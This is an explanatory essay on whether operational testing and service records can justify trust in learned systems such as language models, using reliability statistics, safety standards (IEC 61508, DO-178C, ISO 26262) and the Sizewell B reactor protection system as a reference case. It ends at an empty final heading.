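# Can operational testing justify trust in learned systems without a causal account?

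## Trust from a record of behaviour and trust from understanding

Operational testing means running a system under the conditions of its intended use, or a faithful sample of them, to measure how often it fails. Field records count as a form of it, since they also consist of real uses and observed outcomes. Some safety standards let an assessor accept software partly because it has worked for long enough, even if nobody can fully explain why it works. This reasoning developed around programs written by hand. It is still unclear whether it can also support trust in learned systems, whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data.

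The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has a computer-based protection system that shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong in the plant. According to *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020), engineers put the system's final version through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support the claim that it would fail at most once in a thousand real ones. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives a much larger number of tests and places them after licensing. Either way, the tests were only part of the case for the system. The British regulator also expects "production excellence", meaning evidence that the supplier built the system to the relevant nuclear standards.

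Suppose that for a year a company has run a customer-support assistant built on a large language model. The assistant reads a summary of the customer's account, answers billing questions and passes difficult cases to a person. It has handled a million conversations, and staff have logged few complaints. Yet no one at the company or at the firm that trained the model can trace how its billions of numerical parameters turn a question into an answer. The assistant's record is 200 times as long as a series of 5,000 tests, but is it the same kind of evidence?

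### A program with ten inputs

Most of the terms needed to answer this question come from software reliability engineering. A demand is an occasion when the system must do its job, such as an emergency signal, a trip or a conversation. A failure is an occasion when it does not do what is required. An oracle is whatever decides whether an outcome was a failure, and it may be a specification, a program, a human reviewer or another model. Failures are easy to identify for the reactor, because every simulated emergency should end in a shutdown. A reader has to judge the assistant's answers, and readers miss failures and disagree.

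A hypothetical program accepts one digit, from 0 to 9, and gives a wrong result only for 7. Its failure region, the set of inputs and states on which it fails, therefore contains only the digit 7. The fault is the property of the program that makes it fail there. Anna's work has her enter a 7 once in every five uses of the program, while Ben enters one once in a thousand. An operational profile is the probability distribution of demands and conditions that a system meets in use, so Anna and Ben have different operational profiles.

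The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from the operational profile. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes it as a sum over all possible demands, which in slightly simplified notation is

pfd = Σ P(x) · O(x)

Here P(x) is the probability of demand x under the profile, and O(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. (The international standard IEC 61508 uses pfd more narrowly, for the failure of a safety function when the plant needs it.) The ten-input program fails only on 7, so its pfd is the probability of that input, which is 1/5 for Anna and 1/1,000 for Ben. Ben has about a 37 per cent chance of seeing no failures in a thousand uses, but such a record would not justify Anna's trust in the same program, since it would fail on about one in five of her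 uses.

The same thing happens with real software. Operating systems can be far more reliable at one site than at another, so Littlewood holds that reliability belongs to a product in a particular environment. Zhao cites a language model, GPT-4o, that scored 90.9 per cent on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2 per cent on another. A user who asked nine questions like the first set for every one like the second would get right answers about 87 per cent of the time. If the proportions were reversed, the figure would be about 59 per cent. These mixtures are only illustrations, since nobody measured what real users ask, but they show that a model's overall score is a poor guide to how often it will be right for a particular user.

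The term "input" needs more care than the toy program suggests, because it has to cover everything that can affect the outcome. Littlewood and Strigini (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, include the load on the computer, memory left over from earlier programs and even a defective memory cell, if testers care about their effects. For a control program that reads two sensors a hundred times in one run, a single input is the whole sequence of two hundred readings. Similarly, the assistant's input at the tenth turn of a conversation includes the nine turns before it, the company's instructions and any documents the software has fetched.

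Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) point out in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* that programmers usually identify a fault by the change that fixed it, and that many different changes could have fixed the same failure. Two teams debugging the same program may therefore report different sets of faults. Frankl and colleagues instead work with sets of failing inputs, which anyone can define without agreeing on what is wrong inside the program. This matters for learned systems, where there is often no faulty line to point to. The sum above includes a profile and a verdict on each output but no term for the internal workings, so an assessor can apply the definition of pfd to a neural network.

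### Why deterministic software has a failure probability

A program that fails on a particular input will fail on it again. Engineers call such failures systematic, in contrast to the random failures of hardware that wears out. Littlewood calls it misleading to conclude from this contrast that probability has no place in assessing software. "Systematic" describes how a fault produces a failure once the right circumstances arise. An operator cares about the sequence of failures over time, which depends on when those circumstances arise, and nobody knows that in advance.

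The assessor does not know which inputs will come or which inputs trigger failures. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatory, from the Latin for dice, and the second epistemic, because it is a lack of knowledge about something already settled. An assessor who has found the bad digit in the ten-input program is left with only aleatory uncertainty, but both kinds remain for a program with more possible inputs than anyone could try.

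Ladkin (2015), in *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, makes the point with an urn model from probability theory. Each time the program runs, someone writes the input on a ball and puts it in an urn, using a white ball if the run succeeded and a black one if it failed. A given input always gets the same colour. After a long period of use, common inputs appear on many balls and rare ones on few. Drawing balls at random, and replacing each one, then gives a black ball with a fixed probability, even though the program contains no randomness. The argument assumes that every run starts from the same initial state and that whoever records the colours makes no mistakes.

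Language models do contain some randomness, because operators commonly set them to pick at random among likely next words. The same request may therefore get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. An assessor can handle this by counting the random draw as part of the input, or by letting O(x) take any value between 0 and 1 to represent the chance of failure on demand x. The sum works either way, but the assessor loses the convenience of a failure region with a sharp boundary.

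A committee of the US National Academies recorded a controversy among software engineers over whether failure probabilities for software can be accurate, and even over whether software fails randomly. The committee still preferred to include these probabilities in nuclear risk assessments, because the alternative was to leave software failures out. A later expert panel, reported in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Quantitative Software Reliability Models for Digital Protection Systems* (2013), called software failure "basically a deterministic process" and justified the use of probability by our incomplete knowledge of the variables involved. That reason applies to a language model at least as strongly as to a reactor protection system. It shows that a failure probability is meaningful, but leaves open whether anyone can estimate it well.

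### Three things called a causal account

People who object to trusting a system on its record alone often say that someone ought to understand it, which could mean at least three things.

A causal account explains how a system's internal workings produce its behaviour. For conventional software, this starts from the source code, which engineers can read and analyse. The automated analysis of the code at Sizewell B was the largest exercise of its type ever attempted, but Littlewood reports that it could not handle some of the more complex parts. People understand far more of the reactor system's mechanism than of the language model's, but their understanding of the reactor system is still incomplete.

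A causal account of the conditions is knowledge of which features of inputs, state and environment can change whether the system fails. For a reactor protection system, the relevant events include loss of coolant, pump failure and control rod failure, each of which affects temperature, pressure, coolant flow and neutron flux differently. An assessor could know all this without reading the code. With language models, the relevant conditions can be hard to guess. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues on LLaMA-2-13B, an older and fairly small model, in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A tester who treated the differently formatted prompts as the same question would have missed a condition that greatly affected accuracy.

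The last sense covers who built the system, by what process, from what materials and with what checks. Production excellence is an account of this sort, and so is a description of a model's training data and procedure. On its own, such an account is weak evidence about any particular product. Littlewood argues that there is little data on how reliable the products of a given process are, and that even plentiful data would only let an assessor estimate their average reliability.

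Operational testing does not, in principle, require an account of how a system works, but it is harder to do without an account of the conditions in which the system is used. Someone who builds an artificial set of test demands has to know what varies in real use and how often, or the tests will contain the wrong mixture of conditions. A sample taken directly from real use avoids part of this difficulty, because it contains the conditions that matter in roughly the right proportions even if no one has identified them. The assessor must still judge whether future use will resemble past use, which requires some idea of which changes would make a difference.

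The two routes to trust also yield different knowledge. A record of behaviour lets an assessor estimate how much of the operational profile falls inside the failure region, but it may reveal very little about which inputs make up that region. A good account of the mechanism could identify those inputs, but the assessor would still have to find out how often they occur in use.

### Finding faults and measuring how often they strike

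Not every test adds to the relevant kind of record. Frankl and colleagues distinguish debug testing, in which testers look for failures so that programmers can remove their causes, from operational testing, in which testers reproduce normal use and wait for failures to occur. A debug tester given the ten-input program would try every digit once and find the failure within ten runs, but would not learn whether the user is Anna or Ben. Zhao compares debug testing to driving practice, where the instructor keeps returning to whatever the learner does badly, and compares acceptance testing to the driving exam.

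The distinction matters in practice because some faults appear far more often than others. In a study published in 1984, Adams sorted the faults in nine large IBM software products by the average time each would take to appear. About a third would each appear roughly once in 5,000 years of use, while those that would appear about every 19 months made up around one per cent of the total or less. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred of the 5,000-year faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing a single fault that appears every five years lowers it by 0.2. The number of faults corrected is therefore poor evidence of reliability.

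Measurement requires random selection. In current nuclear practice, as Kuball (2024) describes it in slides for the operator EDF Energy, testers draw demands at random from a model of the device's anticipated use, an oracle checks every result, and the results give an upper bound on the probability of failure on demand (pfd). Most public benchmarks for language models are closer to debug testing, because their designers tend to choose difficult questions that bring out differences between models. Assessors can sometimes use such results for measurement if they know how the questions were selected and reweight the results to match real use, but reweighting cannot make up for kinds of demand that the benchmark left out.

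### What a justified claim looks like

Operational testing measures reliability, which is whether a system provides the required service without failure under stated conditions. Safety is freedom from intolerable harm, and security is protection against threats, including deliberate attacks. An assistant that often words its replies awkwardly may be unreliable but safe, while one that almost never fails may be unsafe if its rare failures cause serious harm. For security, there is the further problem that attackers don't choose their inputs according to the operational profile. An attacker who learns that the ten-input program fails on the digit 7 can make it fail every time, whatever Ben's figure of one in a thousand. A low failure rate in ordinary use can support an argument for safety or security, but the argument also needs an analysis of possible harms or attackers.

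Justified trust here means a warranted claim about future failures in a stated use. It differs from a feeling of confidence and from reliability itself, since a system may be excellent without anyone having grounds to say so before it goes into service. Zhao gives an example of such a claim for a billing assistant, using hypothetical numbers. A named version of the service is acceptable for a specified population of customers only if assessors can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 2.5 per cent of billing-dispute conversations will end in a serious failure, such as materially wrong advice or the disclosure of private account details. If the tests give an estimate of 1.8 per cent with an upper bound of 2.9 per cent, the evidence does not support acceptance, because a true rate above the limit remains compatible with the results. The claim has the same form as the one for the reactor,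 where the limit was one failure in a thousand demands and the confidence level was 99 per cent.

The company with a million conversations cannot yet make a claim of this form. It has a count of complaints, and customers do not complain about errors they fail to notice. The developer may have changed the model several times during the year, so the record may combine results from different systems. Some of the conversations may have come from the same customers or concerned the same billing error, which would make them weaker evidence than a million separate trials. The reactor engineers, by contrast, had a known list of emergencies, a system that returned to the same starting state after each test, and a single correct response to look for. In Zhao's view, the concepts of reliability apply unchanged to language models, but every step of the modelling becomes harder. If that is right, the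 assistant's record is the same general kind of evidence as the reactor's, and its value depends on assumptions that the reactor engineers could check and the company has so far taken for granted.

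## What safety standards accept as proof from use

Safety standards turn several of these assumptions into conditions that a supplier must meet before relying on a record of use. The most general is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It covers electrical and electronic systems, including their software, that carry out safety functions. A safety function controls a hazard, for example by opening a relief valve when a chemical reactor overheats. The aircraft, car and nuclear industries have their own rules, which treat past use quite differently.

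### Safety integrity levels

Engineers applying IEC 61508 assign each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, according to how reliable it has to be. The level sets a range for the probability of failure on demand (pfd) if the plant needs the function only occasionally, or for dangerous failures per hour if the function runs continuously or responds to frequent demands. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces these ranges alongside figures from Annex D of the standard's Part 7 for how much failure-free use would support a claim at each level. The figures shown here are for 95 per cent confidence.

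| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Failure-free demands | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion |

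A single device would have to run for more than 340,000 years to reach three billion hours, so only the supplier of a very large number of identical devices could collect that record. The figures come from a formula for runs of trials without failure. They are about 50 per cent higher at 99 per cent confidence.

Annex D of Part 7 is informative, meaning that it offers guidance and imposes no requirements. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, call its information sparse and sometimes misleading. Assessors had told Ladkin that many developers wanted to "put in the numbers" from their operating records and read off a SIL. Ladkin and Littlewood think this generally won't work, because the conditions the formula assumes do not hold.

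A SIL applies to a whole safety function, which usually involves a sensor, a program and something physical such as a valve. The program has the same level as the function it serves. Each level has a failure rate attached, but Ladkin and Littlewood point out that IEC 61508 doesn't require engineers to show that the program meets it. Instead, engineers follow recommended development methods. The standard also recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly at SIL 4, but Ladkin and Littlewood knew of very few cases in which anyone had adequately demonstrated a program's reliability to an assessor. Acceptance of new software therefore usually depends mostly on how people built it, although Littlewood had argued that such evidence reveals little about a particular product.

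### When software counts as proven in use

Engineers often want to reuse an existing program, such as an operating system, and IEC 61508 provides three routes for this. The supplier can show that the original developers followed the standard. If they did not, the supplier can gather whatever specifications, analyses and test results exist and have an assessor judge whether they are good enough. Or the supplier can claim that the software is proven in use, based on its documented operating history.

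The standard's second edition (2010) handled operating history awkwardly. Its part on software referred to conditions in another part that does not cover software. The standard also required only that the new use be "sufficiently similar" to the old one. Ladkin (2013) invented a case in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* to show why this requirement was too lax.

A supplier has installed a hundred temperature sensors that run the same version of a program, and they have logged more than half a million hours without a dangerous failure. The sensors have worked in air at about 100°C. The temperature has occasionally jumped to 500°C, and each time the operator has shut the plant down and restarted it. A new customer's plant reaches such extremes for a few hours every day, which is within the sensor's specification. The new sensors also contain replacement chips that report errors more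 often in harsh conditions.

The program can handle errors, but it has never had to handle four at once. The third time this happens without a restart, its error log overflows and the program stops. The sensor now fails about once every two weeks, in a function for which SIL 1 allows roughly one dangerous failure in ten years. The original record was accurate, but the restarts had hidden the fault. An assessor could have foreseen the failures only by knowing that restarts, heat and simultaneous errors mattered.

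IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), which engineers usually cite as TS 61508-3-1, sets separate conditions for software and replaces "sufficiently similar" with a much stricter test. The supplier must document every combination of input data, execution order and timing that will occur in the new use. The same combinations must have occurred in the old use with the same relative frequency, and the supplier must justify that comparison. The hardware and the pattern of demands must be identical.

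The supplier also needs a description of the software that meets the standard's rules for a requirements specification, and evidence that the documentation is complete. Engineers must then test the software together with the hardware it will run on, stating the goal of each test and how confidently the results support it. A supplier who does all this can claim the status only for functions at SIL 1 or SIL 2.

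Hours of operation are thus a small part of the evidence. *Technical Guide Proven in Use* (2023), from the 61508 Association, an industry group that promotes the standard, lists similar requirements for equipment in general. Besides the recorded hours, a user needs a formal system for collecting reliability data that separates safe failures from dangerous ones, a way to assess those data, and evidence that the applications are clearly comparable. The user also needs evidence about the manufacturer's management, quality and configuration. The count of customer complaints held by the company with the billing assistant would not meet even the data collection requirement.

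### Why a long log may not be enough

Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to use an operating system in a SIL 3 function and has detailed logs of about 100 million hours without failure. That is more than the 46 million hours Ladkin and Littlewood's table requires for 99 per cent confidence, but less than Annex D's table requires. Annex D's figures are ten times higher because they correspond to the strict end of each SIL range, while Ladkin and Littlewood's correspond to the lenient end.

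One run of an operating system lasts from start-up to shut-down, and its input is everything that arrives in between, including the order and timing, so a run is very unlikely ever to repeat exactly. Even 100 million hours of use therefore cover only a small fraction of the possible inputs. The client would have to show that future runs will draw on the same inputs in the same proportions, which is a worse problem than the choice of table. Ladkin and Littlewood could not see how anyone would show this in practice.

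A language model has the same problem, because long conversations hardly ever repeat word for word. A note in IEC's 2016 specification recommends dividing the input data into mathematical partitions, which could save a supplier from having to treat every input separately. Engineers can often explain why a sensor program treats all temperatures between two limits alike. The reasons for grouping inputs this way are weaker for a language model, as Sclar and colleagues showed in their experiment on prompt formats.

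The specification also restricts reuse because hidden states can affect how software runs even when the documented combination of inputs, order and timing is exactly the same. It states that proof may be difficult where the inputs are analogue data or a clock signal. The billing assistant would be even harder to document because its input includes the whole conversation so far.

### Aircraft and cars

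Developers of aircraft software follow DO-178C, a document from the American standards body RTCA. They assign each program a level based on how serious its failure would be, and the level determines which planning, review and testing objectives they must meet. Daniels and Tudor quote a warning in DO-178C that developing software to a level does not imply a failure rate. DO-178C also contains no guidance on reliability models, because those available did not give "results in which confidence can be placed".

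Daniels and Tudor read this as rejecting the statistical techniques that IEC 61508 accepts. However, the passage they quote concerns only predictions from development data, such as a program's structure or the rate at which developers found defects. It does not directly apply to tests with randomly selected demands.

Past use has a limited role under DO-178C, which lists product service history as an alternative method. An applicant can get some certification credit by showing that the history provides equivalent safety. The certifying authority considers how long the software has been in service, how many errors occurred, whether the earlier environment is relevant, whether users reported problems reliably and whether the version was stable. Daniels and Tudor report strong industry lobbying to accept software on its service history even if its developers followed no standard. They oppose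 this, partly because they doubt that a program has the same chance of success every time it runs.

One defence of DO-178C itself relies on a service record. By 2021 about 27,000 commercial jets were in service, and in nearly thirty years nobody had attributed the loss of an aircraft in passenger service to software that was developed under DO-178B or DO-178C and failed to implement its requirements. This is good evidence about a way of building software, but it is not a record of any one program. It also depends on what counts as a failure. In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019, the software met its requirements, but those requirements had it push the nose fully down after a sensor failed. The accidents therefore don't count against this record, although anyone judging by the safety of the flight would have recorded a catastrophic failure.

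Car makers use ISO 26262, an adaptation of IEC 61508 with its own safety levels, from ASIL A to the strictest, ASIL D. Its proven-in-use clause comes closer than DO-178C to accepting a service record because of its length. At ASIL D, the maker needs about 1.2 billion hours of service without an observable incident, which supports an incident rate below one per billion hours at 70 per cent confidence. A million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would accumulate those hours in three years.

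The clause also requires that the new use be the same as the old one or very similar, and that the maker have records of the part's configuration and an analysis of any changes. An observable incident is one reported to the manufacturer, so the count depends on drivers and garages noticing what went wrong. Changes are harder to analyze in a learned component. Programmers who alter one function in a conventional program can often show which other functions the change affects, but retraining a neural network may alter all its parameters, which leaves the maker little basis for counting the old version's hours toward the new one.

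### A modest target at Sizewell B

Statistical testing of the protection system at Sizewell B was one part of a larger safety case. The system's target of one failure in a thousand demands would lie at the strict end of SIL 2, where Annex D's figure is 4,600 failure-free demands at 99 per cent confidence. A series of 5,000 successful tests exceeds that. The comparison is only for scale, since the station began operating before the first edition of IEC 61508 appeared. The engineers had to simulate the emergencies because a reactor with one real emergency a year would take 4,600 years to accumulate 4,600 demands.

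The target could be this modest because the reactor has a separate, hard-wired protection system that can shut it down if the computers do not. Without that backup, the engineers would have needed to show a much lower pfd, which takes proportionally more tests. A target of one in 100,000 would have required 460,000 tests without a failure. Sizewell B is therefore a precedent for using a statistical test, together with evidence of production excellence, to support one limited claim about a system whose construction and surroundings the assessors knew well.

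### The rules for learned systems in late 2026

As of October 2026, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is still in force. IEC (2026) registered the final draft of the third edition's software part in June, and voting is due to close on 13 November. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the likely publication date.

The new edition will give operating history a larger role. According to the summary of changes from IEC (2026), the software part adopts the conditions of the 2016 specification and extends them to systematic capability 3 and 4. Systematic capability grades how well a component is protected against design faults and corresponds to the SIL at which engineers may use it, so the proven-in-use route would no longer stop at SIL 2. IEC (2026) has also revised the statistical annex in Part 7, with new wording, explanations and examples.

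The 2010 edition mentions artificial intelligence only as a technique for correcting faults, and recommends against it from SIL 2 upwards. The third edition adds a clarification about artificial intelligence to the scope of Part 1. According to the IEC (2026) summary, however, the related requirements are limited to hazard and risk analysis, with references to outside guidance for the rest. The summary mentions no test that a neural network could pass on the basis of its operating record.

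ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, offers guidance but no requirements, so a component cannot qualify under it. The report sorts AI technologies into three classes by how well engineers can assess them. Existing safety standards are enough for the first class. They are not enough for the second, but engineers can identify the properties they need and methods for achieving them. For the third, engineers cannot do this. A long record of good behaviour would not by itself move a technology to another class, because the classes depend on the available assessment methods. The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to build on the report with requirements, guidance and worked examples. Both place AI within an engineered safety process in which measured performance is one kind of evidence.

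ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles. It requires developers to present a safety argument that covers the training data, model design, testing and monitoring after release. Good test results support this argument but cannot replace the rest of it.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe for its stated use. It sets no mileage after which a vehicle counts as safe. Developers must link field measurements to particular claims in the safety case. For example, if vehicles brake late for pedestrians more often than the developers assumed in the safety case, the developers have to revisit the argument even if nobody has been hurt.

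### What has to accompany the record

None of these standards accepts a record of behaviour on its own. They also require other evidence, chiefly a causal account of the conditions of use and records of who made the system and which version is running, rather than an explanation of the mechanism. The 2016 IEC specification defines a reused function by its requirements, not its program code, so the supplier describes what the software does. ISO 26262's clause depends on a stable part, comparable use and dependable reporting. An assessor could in principle check such things for a system that nobody fully understands.

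Ladkin and Littlewood hold that statistics alone are rarely enough to assess conventional software, and that assessors usually need to know its internal design as well. For instance, someone has to establish that a program returns to the same state after each run, and the design is an obvious place to look. They add that knowledge of the internal workings is rarely if ever sufficient on its own either.

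In one of their examples, the developer of a moderately critical program assured assessors that it did not depend on satellite positioning signals. The program had no use for location data, and the developer had deliberately tried to avoid such a dependence. But when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended, which revealed a dependence that its own developer had missed.

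Assessors can experiment on a language model in the same way, by changing the format of a prompt or the length of a conversation and measuring what happens. But the assessors with the jammer had a specific suspicion to test, and with free-form language it is much harder to know what to try or when to stop. If someone proposed the billing assistant for a safety function, even at SIL 1, the claim that it was proven in use would be hard to defend even if no one asked how its parameters work, because the company could not list the inputs.

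## From failure-free operation to a bound on the failure rate

The demand and hour figures in IEC 61508 come from one short calculation. It treats a system's record as a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials that each succeed or fail, with the same probability of failure every time. Real systems may not behave like this, but the calculation shows how much a failure-free record would prove if they did.

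### The zero-failure bound

A system that fails on each demand with probability p passes one demand with probability 1 − p, and n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a thousand, the system will pass 100 demands in a row about 90 per cent of the time, so passing 100 demands hardly distinguishes it from a perfect system. It will pass 1,000 in a row about 37 per cent of the time, and 4,603 only 1 per cent of the time.

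An assessor who has seen a long clean record can therefore rule out values of p that would have made such a record very unlikely. Let α be the largest acceptable chance of passing a system whose failure probability is at or above the limit. The assessor needs enough demands that

(1 − p)^n ≤ α

for every p at or above the limit. It is enough to check the limit itself, because a worse system is even less likely to pass. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

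n ≈ −ln(α) / p

At 95 per cent confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the assessor needs about 3/p demands without a failure. At 99 per cent confidence, α is 0.01 and the requirement rises to about 4.6/p. Conversely, n demands without a failure support an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence.

Extra confidence is therefore cheap by comparison with a lower failure rate, since a limit ten times stricter takes ten times as many demands.

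For systems that run continuously, engineers model failures as a Poisson process with a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of t hours without a failure is then e^(−λt), and the same steps give t = 4.6/λ at 99 per cent confidence. Littlewood gives the example of a control system that should average 10,000 hours, or a little over a year, between failures. Supporting that claim takes about 46,000 hours of failure-free testing, or more than five years.

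The confidence level describes the test, not the particular system that passed it. Suppose a hundred suppliers submit systems whose failure rates are all slightly above the target. A test at 95 per cent confidence will accept about five of them, none of which meets the target. To estimate the probability that an accepted system meets its target, an assessor needs some idea of how reliable such systems usually are.

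### The figures for each SIL

Annex D of IEC 61508 applies the zero-failure formula to the strict end of each SIL range, while *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) applies it to the lenient end.

| SIL | Lenient end | Demands at 95% | Demands at 99% | Strict end | Demands at 95% | Demands at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 46 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
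| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |

A supplier with 3,000 failure-free demands could therefore claim SIL 3 from Ladkin's figures but only SIL 2 from Annex D. Meeting the lenient end of the range is enough to show that a failure probability lies within the range or below it. But a program that only just meets the lenient end uses up the safety function's entire allowance for failure and leaves none for the sensor or the valve, whereas the strict end leaves some margin for them.

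### When some demands fail

A failure during the test does not make a bound impossible, but it does raise the price. With one failure allowed, the assessor has to add the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none, so the condition becomes

(1 − p)^n + n·p·(1 − p)^(n−1) ≤ α

Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a system must handle about 4,600 demands without failure to show, with 99 per cent confidence, that its probability of failure per demand is below one in a thousand. The requirement rises to about 6,600 demands with one failure, 8,400 with two and 18,800 with nine.

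A test that allows no failures is the shortest, but it rejects many good systems. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 demands, a system that fails once in 2,000 is twice as good as required, yet it would get through 4,603 demands without a failure only 10 per cent of the time. If testers decided in advance to run 18,778 demands and allow nine failures, the same system would pass a little over half the time. Suppliers who want to pass a zero-failure test reliably therefore need a system that fails far less often than the limit.

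These figures apply only if nobody changes the system during the test. Engineers usually want to fix any failure they see, and a fix may introduce a new fault. Littlewood points out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix could do, and that earlier fixes provide little evidence about the latest one. For safety-critical software, he thinks the cautious course is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free operation since the last fix.

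The alternative is a reliability growth model, which predicts reliability by extrapolating from the lengthening gaps between failures as engineers remove faults. Littlewood applied one to a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of running time, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 seconds. After 130 failures and 74,364 seconds, the estimate was 1,054 seconds. Running time had increased nearly twelvefold but the estimate less than fourfold, because the faults that caused frequent failures had appeared early, and the remaining ones were harder to find and brought less benefit when fixed. Littlewood found the same diminishing returns in every set of failure data that his research centre had analysed.

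### What a clean record predicts

Bayesian statistics expresses the missing view of how good the system might be as a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible value of p before the test. The assessor then updates this distribution with the test results. The simplest prior is uniform, with every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely.

After n successes, the assessor weights each value of p by (1 − p)^n, its chance of producing that record. The chance of passing m more demands is the weighted average of (1 − p)^m over all values of p. Both integrals are simple, and the result is

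P(m more successes) = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

Setting m equal to n gives (n + 1)/(2n + 1). This is 2/3 after one success and about 52 per cent after ten, and it quickly approaches one half. So a system that has worked for some period without failing has only about an even chance of working for as long again without failing.

With this prior, Littlewood and Strigini get nearly the same bounds as the classical method. After 4,602 demands without a failure, the assessor can be 99 per cent sure that the probability of failure is below one in a thousand. The assessor should also put the probability of at least one failure in the next 1,000 demands at about 18 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini warn that treating the 99 per cent bound as near certainty would be dangerously misleading, because the remaining 1 per cent covers every failure probability from one in a thousand to certain failure.

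They prefer to state the requirement as a prediction, such as the chance of surviving the next 1,000 demands. A failure during the test then requires much more additional testing. A system that fails once needs 6,635 demands in total to recover the 99 per cent bound, but 9,681 to recover the same chance of surviving its next 1,000 demands.

The uniform prior is a strong assumption, although it looks neutral. It assigns a probability of one half to the system failing on more than half of all demands, and only one in a thousand to the system already meeting a target of one failure per thousand demands. An assessor with evidence of good engineering could defend a more favourable prior.

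The answer also depends on how the assessor divides up the inputs. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of demand and the system has passed 100 tests of each. A single uniform prior for the whole system gives an expected failure probability of 1 in 1,002. Separate uniform priors for the ten kinds give 1 in 102, because the assessor is assuming that success on one kind is no evidence about the others. Littlewood and Strigini consider that assumption usually unrealistic for conventional software, where different demands run some of the same code and the same team wrote all of it.

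### The limit on ultra-high reliability

Some industries set targets that no feasible test could confirm. Littlewood cites a target of one failure in a billion hours for aircraft flight control, and says people have mentioned one in a trillion for some railway applications. A thousand copies running side by side would need about 525 years without a failure to support the aircraft target, which is the strict end of SIL 4, at 99 per cent confidence. The railway figure would take a thousand times as long.

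Ladkin and Littlewood refer readers to two papers from 1993 for a thorough treatment of the problem. Butler and Finelli used classical statistics to reach the conclusion in their title, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Littlewood credits the Bayesian argument about even odds to the other paper, *Assessment of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, which he wrote with Strigini.

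In the continuous form of the Bayesian argument, a system that has run for t hours without failure has a t/(t + s) chance of running for s more without failure. After 10,000 failure-free hours, the chance of surviving the next billion is about 1 in 100,000. If an assessor finishes such a test confident that the system will fail less than once in a billion hours, nearly all of that confidence must come from something other than the test.

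One way round the limit would be to combine several programs written by different teams for the same job. If three programs each failed once in a thousand demands, and their failures were independent, all three would fail together only once in a billion. But Littlewood cites 1986 experiments by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions did not fail independently. Programmers tend to make similar mistakes, and some inputs are difficult for everyone. Measuring how often the versions fail together would take as long as testing any other system with such a low failure rate.

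Littlewood adds that these limits apply to what people can demonstrate before a system enters service, not to how reliable engineers can make it. A few very reliable systems have built up the necessary record in use, but their users bore the risk in the meantime. The same arithmetic, applied to miles driven, limits what test drives can show about automated cars.

### A billion conversations

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) say in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people send language models billions of queries a day. At that scale, a model with an impressive test record could still fail many times.

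Suppose a developer tests a model on 3 million conversations drawn from real use and finds no serious failure. By the 3/n rule, the developer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the model fails seriously in fewer than one conversation in a million. A rate just under that limit would produce about 1,000 serious failures in a billion conversations. The true rate may be far lower, but an assessor who started from a uniform prior would still expect about 333 serious failures in those billion conversations, and would put the chance of none at about 0.3 per cent.

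A service that handles a billion conversations a day gets through 3 million in a little over four minutes, but someone has to judge the outcomes. At one minute per conversation, human review would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. To show with the same confidence that a billion conversations should produce no more than one failure, the developer would first need to observe 3 billion without a failure.

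Modest claims are much easier to support. Zhao's hypothetical limit for a billing assistant was serious failure in 2.5 per cent of billing disputes. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the assistant meets this limit would take 119 randomly chosen disputes with no serious failure, or about 190 with one. A company could have people read that many conversations carefully in a few days. Operational testing can provide useful evidence about a language model when failure rates of one in a hundred, or even one in ten thousand, are tolerable. When a single failure would be very serious and the number of uses is very large, a practical amount of testing cannot show that the failure rate is low enough.

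### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

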